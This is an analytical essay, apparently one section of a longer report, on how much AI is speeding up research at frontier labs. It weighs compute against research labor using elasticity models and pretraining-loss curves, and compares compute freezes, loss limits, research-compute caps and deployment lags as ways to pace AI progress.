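If researchers are not really ten times as fast, something else must explain part of the acceleration. Karthik Tadepalli, who built one of the simulations described earlier, thinks it is experimental compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas and code to test would also want to run more tests. He calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%.

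The calculation uses Greenblatt's formula. If AI makes labor K times as productive and chips cost the same however many a lab uses, the lab gets the most for its money by also increasing experimental compute K-fold. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. Doubling the pace of progress therefore requires doubling both labor and compute, whereas with compute fixed, labor would have to rise 3.5-fold. Measured in logarithms, labor contributes 55% of the speedup and compute 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to experimental compute, with the remaining 20% unexplained.

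Other combinations of labor and compute can also double algorithmic progress:

| Experimental compute, relative to its earlier trend | Labor needed to double algorithmic progress | Share of the gain due to labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 times | 100% |
| 1.2 times | 3.0 times | 88% |
| 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 74% |
| 2 times | 2.0 times | 55% |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 29% |

Only compute beyond the earlier trend counts here, because the old pace already included the usual yearly growth. The 2.5-fold increase in researcher productivity that Kwa estimates would be enough if Anthropic had about 1.5 times the experimental compute it would have had on its earlier trend.

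METR's interviews provide some support for this. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one Anthropic researcher who said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. Another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." This is what one would expect if faster coding had moved the constraint toward experiments.

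But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a rational company would do, and no public figure shows how much Anthropic's experimental compute grew. Total spending is better documented. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) reports that the company's compute bill, including infrastructure, came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. If spending was already growing fourfold a year before October 2025, Anthropic belongs in the first row of the table. The total includes the chips that serve customers, so research's share could have grown or shrunk.

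Tadepalli concedes that the assumption of a constant chip price is also doubtful. A lab gets more experimental compute by buying chips or diverting them from training and customers, and each additional chip may cost more than the last. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that labor would account for 80% of the gain only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute. If labor and compute are complements, even a fourfold rise would leave labor's share under 75%. Anthropic could also have been slow to move chips to research, but it would need to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" by that. The required rise in cost is easier to believe, because a chip moved to research stops earning revenue, and that loss could grow steeply for a company with fast-growing sales.

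METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. It may have credited AI with the effect of extra experiments because they became worth running only once AI could write the code for them. In that case, AI caused most of the acceleration, since Anthropic would not have run the experiments without it. But AI's help would also have achieved less without the extra compute. If labor and experimental compute both doubled, research would be twice as fast as before, but without the additional compute it would be only 1.46 times as fast.

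The difference affects how the company's own rules apply. Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress," which applies when capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. The acceleration must plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing for its share sale on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Tadepalli argues that his result supports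 rules that restrict research compute directly.

### Two companies' loss curves

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity) of 13 models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any later training in reasoning or conversation. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gives the correct token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51.

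OpenAI measured all the models on the same set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The probability that a typical model assigns to the correct token therefore used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Ordinary scaling laws predict that the decline would slow, because each further reduction takes a larger multiple of training compute.

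The ratio of seven is high in large part because measured progress was so slow in the first period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years by training pretrained models to reason, and loss does not measure that progress.

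*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains the break without attributing any of it to automated AI research. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the methods people had developed in the meantime, and then trained larger models on chips it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for another large run, since outsiders usually estimate that such runs take three to four months. gw presents this as the explanation any other has to beat, but does not claim it is definitely true.

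gw's account resembles the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues described, in which better algorithms have no effect until training runs become large enough to use them. If it is right, the steep part of the curve shows how much progress a company can get from a delayed increase in compute. It would then be evidence for the importance of chips, even though the methods came from research. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, and that graph would go a long way toward settling the matter. A fall in loss at constant compute would have to come from better methods or data.

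The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is unlikely, but mentions a concern that the numbers may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens.

Even if a sevenfold acceleration in loss is real, AI progress may not be close to seven times faster. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. In the more recent mismatch, OpenAI's loss breaks sharply from its trend but two broad capability indices do not. To explain this, METR researchers proposed on December 5 that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens when they answer, according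 to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR calls this a hypothesis and says it has had less review than its usual reports.

Anthropic followed on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows its loss curve next to OpenAI's. Loss falls over time on both. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was responding to Pachocki's proposal that labs use loss to set common limits on their progress. The two falling curves are weak evidence of a shared acceleration. Their levels can't be compared because tokenizers and test data differ between companies. Both graphs also plot loss against time, so Anthropic's curve can't be used to tell how much of the decline came from larger runs. Kaplan also stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the source of much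 of the recent gain in capabilities.

### A doubling that fits every elasticity

All of these measurements come from labs whose compute was growing. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to You. Better models brought in revenue that helped pay for more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025 and, partway through 2026, was on course for eightfold growth.

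When labor and compute grow together, the pace of research says very little about the elasticity of substitution between them. The CES formula with equal weights gives these speed-ups:

| σ | Labor × 4, compute × 3 | Labor × 4, compute unchanged | Labor × 100, compute unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 30 |

The three values in the first column are too close together to distinguish using an estimate with an interval as wide as METR's. Even in the second column, where compute is fixed, the differences are small compared with the uncertainty about how productive Anthropic's researchers have become.

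METR's result could still rule out the tightest bottlenecks if Anthropic's experimental compute were known to have stayed on its old trend. By Greenblatt's accounting, an overall speed-up of 1.9 requires algorithms to improve about 2.35 times as fast. If σ is 0.5 and labor and compute have equal weights, adding labor alone can't make algorithms improve more than 2 times as fast. But an overall speed-up of 1.4 would require algorithms to improve only 1.6 times as fast, which is below that limit. A modest amount of additional compute would also make 2.35 possible.

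METR expects no significant shortage of experimental compute at Anthropic over the next twelve months. Tadepalli finds that believable because Anthropic can get more chips for research whenever its researchers have more ideas to test.

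## What a compute freeze would do under each estimate

Under a compute freeze, Anthropic could no longer get more chips whenever its researchers had more ideas to test. Estimates of σ that fit the 2026 data about equally well then imply very different outcomes. A simple way to compare them is to hold experimental compute fixed while AI multiplies research labor by 10, 100 or 1,000.

### The same chips with a thousand times the labor

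The table shows the immediate speed-up of algorithmic progress. Compute and labor have equal weight unless a row lists other weights, and no effort is lost to duplicated work (λ = 1). The last column gives the time a tenfold efficiency gain would take if the pace with 100 times the labor continued. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency currently triples each year.

| Estimate | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 | Labor × 1,000 | Time for a tenfold gain, labor × 100 |
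|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company budgets, raw compute (σ = 2.58) | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | 3 weeks |
| Greenblatt's exponents (σ = 1, labor 0.55) | 3.5 | 13 | 45 | 2 months |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 2.5 months |
| Cobb-Douglas, compute weight 2/3 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 | 5 months |
| Low end of Davidson's range (ρ = −0.2) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 4 months |
| Manufacturing estimate (ρ = −0.4) | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6 months |
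| No substitution (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 years |

To get the row for ρ = −0.2, raise the amount of labor to the power −0.2, average the result with 1 (for the unchanged compute), and raise that average to the power −5:

- **10 times the labor:** 10^−0.2 = 0.631, the average is 0.815, and 0.815^−5 = 2.8.
- **100 times:** 100^−0.2 = 0.398, the average is 0.699, and the speed-up is 6.0.
- **1,000 times:** 1,000^−0.2 = 0.251, the average is 0.626, and the speed-up is 10.4.

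The bottom row stands for Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate, which is close to zero.

A tenfold efficiency gain adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index if efficiency counts as much as training compute. That is a large step, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, which score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the index, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

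The other assumptions matter nearly as much as σ. With a weight of 2/3 on compute, 1,000 times the labor gives a speed-up of 4.2 instead of 10 at ρ = −0.2, and 2.5 instead of 4.9 at ρ = −0.4. Duplicated work lowers the speed-up most in the optimistic rows. If λ is 0.6, the 330 at the top falls to 32, while the 4.9 near the bottom falls to 2.6.

### After the first doubling

These numbers are starting speeds, and the pace would change as soon as algorithms improved. Ideas would get harder to find, which would slow progress. But better algorithms would also let the same chips run more AI researchers, and might reduce the compute each experiment needs.

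If ρ is −0.2 and labor grows 100-fold, research effort is 6.0 times today's. With the middle values from Davidson and Houlden's simulations, a λ of 0.6 and a φ of 0.75, that makes progress 6.0^0.6, or 2.9, times as fast. At today's threefold yearly gain, algorithms double in efficiency every 7.6 months, so the first doubling would take 2.6 months.

The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, which brings labor to 200 times its original level. If each experiment needs as much compute as before, research effort rises only from 6.0 to 7.2, because labor was already abundant. That speeds up progress by 12%, but new ideas also get harder to find, which slows it by 16%, so the next doubling takes slightly longer. If each experiment needs half the compute, the number of experiments doubles along with labor, and research effort doubles too. Progress then speeds up by 27% after accounting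 for the harder ideas.

| Doubling | Months needed if experiments cost the same | Months needed if experiments get cheaper too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 4.9 | 0.5 |

These estimates treat the pace as constant within each doubling for simplicity. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, would take 40 months if experiments continue to need the same amount of compute and 11 months if they come to need less. At today's pace, ten doublings would take more than six years. A compute bottleneck can therefore prevent an explosion and still leave progress much faster than it is now.

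Davidson and Houlden's values are fairly favorable to acceleration, since they imply returns to research of 2.4. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96, based on OpenAI's budget, progress slows whether or not experiments come to need less compute. The second doubling takes 3.6 months if they need as much compute as before and just over 2.6 months if they need less.

### AI researchers need chips too

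So far, the extra AI researchers have run on chips that weren't needed for experiments. If a lab's total stock of chips is frozen, any chips used to run AI researchers are unavailable for testing their ideas.

In the Cobb-Douglas case, the best division is easy to find. Let s be the share of research chips used for experiments, and suppose AI does all the research labor. The pace of research is then proportional to

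s^α × (1 − s)^(1−α)

Moving chips toward experiments helps as long as the gain, α/s, exceeds the loss, (1 − α)/(1 − s). They are equal when s = α, so each use should get a share of the chips equal to its exponent. With Greenblatt's exponents, 45 of every 100 research chips should run experiments and 55 should run AI researchers. At that split, moving one chip in either direction gains about 1% from one input and loses about 1% from the other.

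Suppose a lab has been running AI researchers on only 5 of every 100 research chips. Moving to 55 gives it 11 times the labor. If the extra chips came from outside, research would go 3.7 times as fast. Because the lab takes them from experiments, which fall from 95 chips to 45, research goes only 2.7 times as fast. That is still far short of a tenfold speed-up, and any further increase in labor has to come from better algorithms.

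The best division also depends on σ. If a is the amount of research labor that one chip supplies, the best ratio of experiment chips to researcher chips is

(α / (1 − α))^σ × a^(1−σ)

When σ is 1, the best ratio of experiment chips to AI-researcher chips doesn't depend on a, so better AI researchers don't change it. When compute and labor are complements (σ below 1), the lab should respond to a rise in labor per chip by moving chips back to experiments. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, a hundredfold rise changes the best ratio from 1:1 to 10:1. Research then goes 3.3 times as fast, compared with 2.0 times if the lab had kept the old division. Further rises in labor per chip could bring the speedup to at most 4 times, with nearly every chip running experiments. When σ is 2, the same hundredfold rise changes the best ratio to 1:100, and most of the chips run AI researchers.

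If compute and research labor are strong complements, better AI therefore gives a lab one extra gain by freeing chips that its AI researchers used to occupy. The gain is small if experiments already take most of the research chips, as they probably do today.

A compute freeze would slow progress further when people still do part of the work. In Tadepalli's model of fixed inference compute, a company that automates too many tasks at once has too few chips for each, so people go back to doing tasks that AI could do. Automation then adds little until AI researchers become more efficient.

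### Freezing chips, training runs or experiments

"Freezing compute" could mean limiting the number of chips, the size of training runs or the compute used for research. These limits affect different parts of the process.

| What stops growing | Experimental compute | Near-frontier experiments a lab can run | Gains from larger training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | Grows only if labs take chips from other uses | Roughly constant | Stop, unless labs give training a larger share |
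| Size of training runs | Keeps growing | Increase | Stop |
| Experimental compute | Fixed | Fall if training runs keep growing | Continue |

Under **a freeze on all chips**, the leading labs could still expand at first by renting or buying compute from other owners. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute is probably outside frontier AI development. Labs could also divert chips from serving their own customers, at the cost of revenue. Once those sources ran out, experiments, AI researchers and final training runs would all have to share a fixed stock.

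A cap on training runs would still let a lab buy chips for research. It would also remove part of the skeptics' argument, because near-frontier experiments would stop growing and their number would stop falling. If experimental compute kept tripling each year, a lab could run nine times as many near-frontier experiments after two years.

The cap would still remove the benefit of larger runs, including that of methods that help more at scale. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, in which only experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If experimental compute keeps growing while training compute stays fixed, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles about every 15 months instead of every seven. If both are fixed, steady exponential growth ends.

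Labs can also get around a cap on run size by changing how they train. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let OpenAI reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training match what would otherwise have taken $200 million of pretraining. A cap also has to be low enough to constrain frontier models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, so a cap at that level would have stopped little of Anthropic's progress that year.

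A cap on experimental compute targets the search for new methods and leaves chips available for customers. By itself, it does not limit AI researchers or training runs, so labs could still apply existing methods at a larger scale.

### How far models improve at a fixed loss

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limiting a result of training instead of an input. Jakub Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reprints the proposal, which predicts "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68–0.70. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member, posting as Tenobrus, who thinks such a limit would be much better than one on compute alone because more efficient use of compute accounts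 for much of the recent acceleration.

A loss limit blocks better pretraining methods as well as bigger runs, but it doesn't block progress in post-training. Ivanov estimated how much progress that leaves in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each one, he measured its pretrained base model's loss on text and code newer than the training data, correcting for differences between tokenizers. He fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from this loss and the finished model's release date.

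Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so models at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35–75%. Tripling training compute adds about 6.9 points too. The result changed little when Ivanov switched between web text, code and other data, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve looks steep because its test consists of code.

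Ivanov concludes that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of AI progress if his result applies to the leading closed models, which he says is far from certain. The figure may well be different under an actual limit. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more staff and chips into post-training, which could speed up progress there. Open-weight developers may also have learned from the answers of stronger closed models, and they would lose that source of improvement if the frontier slowed. The chips available for post-training also grew during those 18 months, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast progress would be at fixed compute.

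Kaplan objects to loss as the only measure for a similar reason. According to his company's data, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. He also worries that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that they would shift effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of unintended behavior. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. They still favor a limit if a third party enforces it, but think current pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

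### Would a chip freeze be enough?

If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective training compute grows 12-fold a year. To match that without more compute, algorithms would have to improve about 2.3 times as fast as they do now. With 100 times the labor, every row of the first table except the last gives a speedup above 2.3. If λ is 0.6, the manufacturing estimate barely falls to 2.3. Under most of these estimates, a chip freeze that began when AI had multiplied research labor a hundredfold would at first leave AI improving at least as fast as it does now.

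A compute freeze would still delay progress somewhat compared with letting the chip supply grow. If we count only the lost growth in training compute, a year's worth of progress would take about 27 months with no substitution, 16 months at ρ = −0.4 and 13.5 months in the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights. The real delay would grow over the following years, because labs would also lose the experiments they could have run with more compute.

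Holding AI near one capability level is a stricter goal. Even if research labor could not substitute for compute at all, algorithms would still become ten times as efficient in about two years, or somewhat longer as ideas got harder to find. A chip freeze could hold capabilities roughly level only if experiments were a tight bottleneck and most new methods also needed larger training runs to be useful. The evidence makes each condition plausible but doesn't establish either.

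Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, similarly notes that governments would have to keep lowering a cap on training runs as algorithms improved, and that dangerous models might eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor. He expects that restraining AI for more than a few months would also require some limits on research.

Those limits could apply to experiments, to AI labor or to both. Suppose AI has already multiplied research labor by 1,000, and a government then cuts one or both inputs to a tenth. The numbers below are multiples of today's pace, with equal weights and λ = 1.

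| Estimate | No limit | A tenth of the labor | A tenth of the experimental compute | A tenth of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2.58 | 330 | 35 | 324 | 33 |
| σ = 1 | 32 | 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
| ρ = −0.2 | 10 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| ρ = −0.4 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| σ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Limiting only experiments barely slows research if labor can easily replace them, and limiting only labor does little if experiments are the bottleneck. Cutting both to a tenth slows research tenfold whatever the elasticity σ is, before adjusting for duplicated work. No government knows σ, so one that wanted to slow research would have good reason to limit both. A smaller workforce also duplicates less of its own work, so with λ at 0.6, the tenfold cut slows research only fourfold.

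### Limiting research compute

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a limit on both inputs in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would cap the share of their compute used for capabilities research, which includes experiments, data generation, training more capable models and the internal inference that supports this work. The rest could go to customers or safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect that to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

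In a made-up example of a company's compute use, capabilities research takes 64%. Capping that share at 15% would cut research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute kept growing fourfold a year, research compute would return to its original level after a little over a year. If a chip freeze were also in place, research compute would stay down for as long as both rules lasted.

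A deployment lag could instead limit AI labor by requiring a company to use models that are, say, six months old for its research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider research compute caps about as good as lags or slightly better. They would prefer to combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more benefit in the long run. The table above gives another reason to combine them, since it shows that a lag is weak where experiments are the bottleneck.

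Tracking chips also makes either rule easier to check. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a rule about which models researchers may use needs an audited account of compute, since a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips. Restrictions on people are less useful once AI can do the research. Barnett suggests that inspectors could track and interview human researchers, who are few, but AI researchers can run anywhere that has enough chips. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run.

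The most practical objection is that research is hard to define. A safety experiment can also teach a company how to make models more capable, and a company could label capabilities work as something else or run it on outside chips. In the longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that basic logging and auditing would not stop a company determined to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% of compute. Under a 15% cap, a company could still do 40% more research than the rules allow. Barnett found that about half of the innovations he listed needed only modest compute, so even a small hidden share could be enough for valuable research.

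Limits also leave companies with unused resources that they can use later. Larsen and colleagues point out that when a cap ended, a company could move its chips back to research, and progress would jump. Under a loss limit or a cap on training runs, companies would have unused algorithms, which a rival could also steal. Larsen and colleagues argue that the delay may still be worth it, especially if governments lift the limits gradually.

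Compute for safety research could come from customers instead of capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Taking compute from customers early on lowered that chance to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cut capability research. The starting probability and the rate at which safety research reduces the danger are both assumptions. Still, the result counts against treating a research cap as the only way to supply compute for safety work. This objection is weaker if the cap is meant to gain time for governments.

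IFP, a Washington think tank, would make the restriction conditional. Governments would first define which kinds of automated research posed severe risks and set thresholds for them. Crossing a threshold would trigger incentives to move resources into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. This avoids slowing research that turns out to be harmless, but it requires measurements good enough to detect in time that research has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has started to publish some such measurements, including how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

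The political objection in the United States is that China would catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the US has about nine times as much AI compute, so it can run more AI researchers and more experiments. That advantage holds for any value of σ because it applies to both inputs. However, if a cap cut the share of compute that American companies use for research from 64% to 15%, while Chinese companies stayed at 64%, the US lead in research compute would shrink from 9:1 to about 2:1. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect an American slowdown to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new algorithms to steal.
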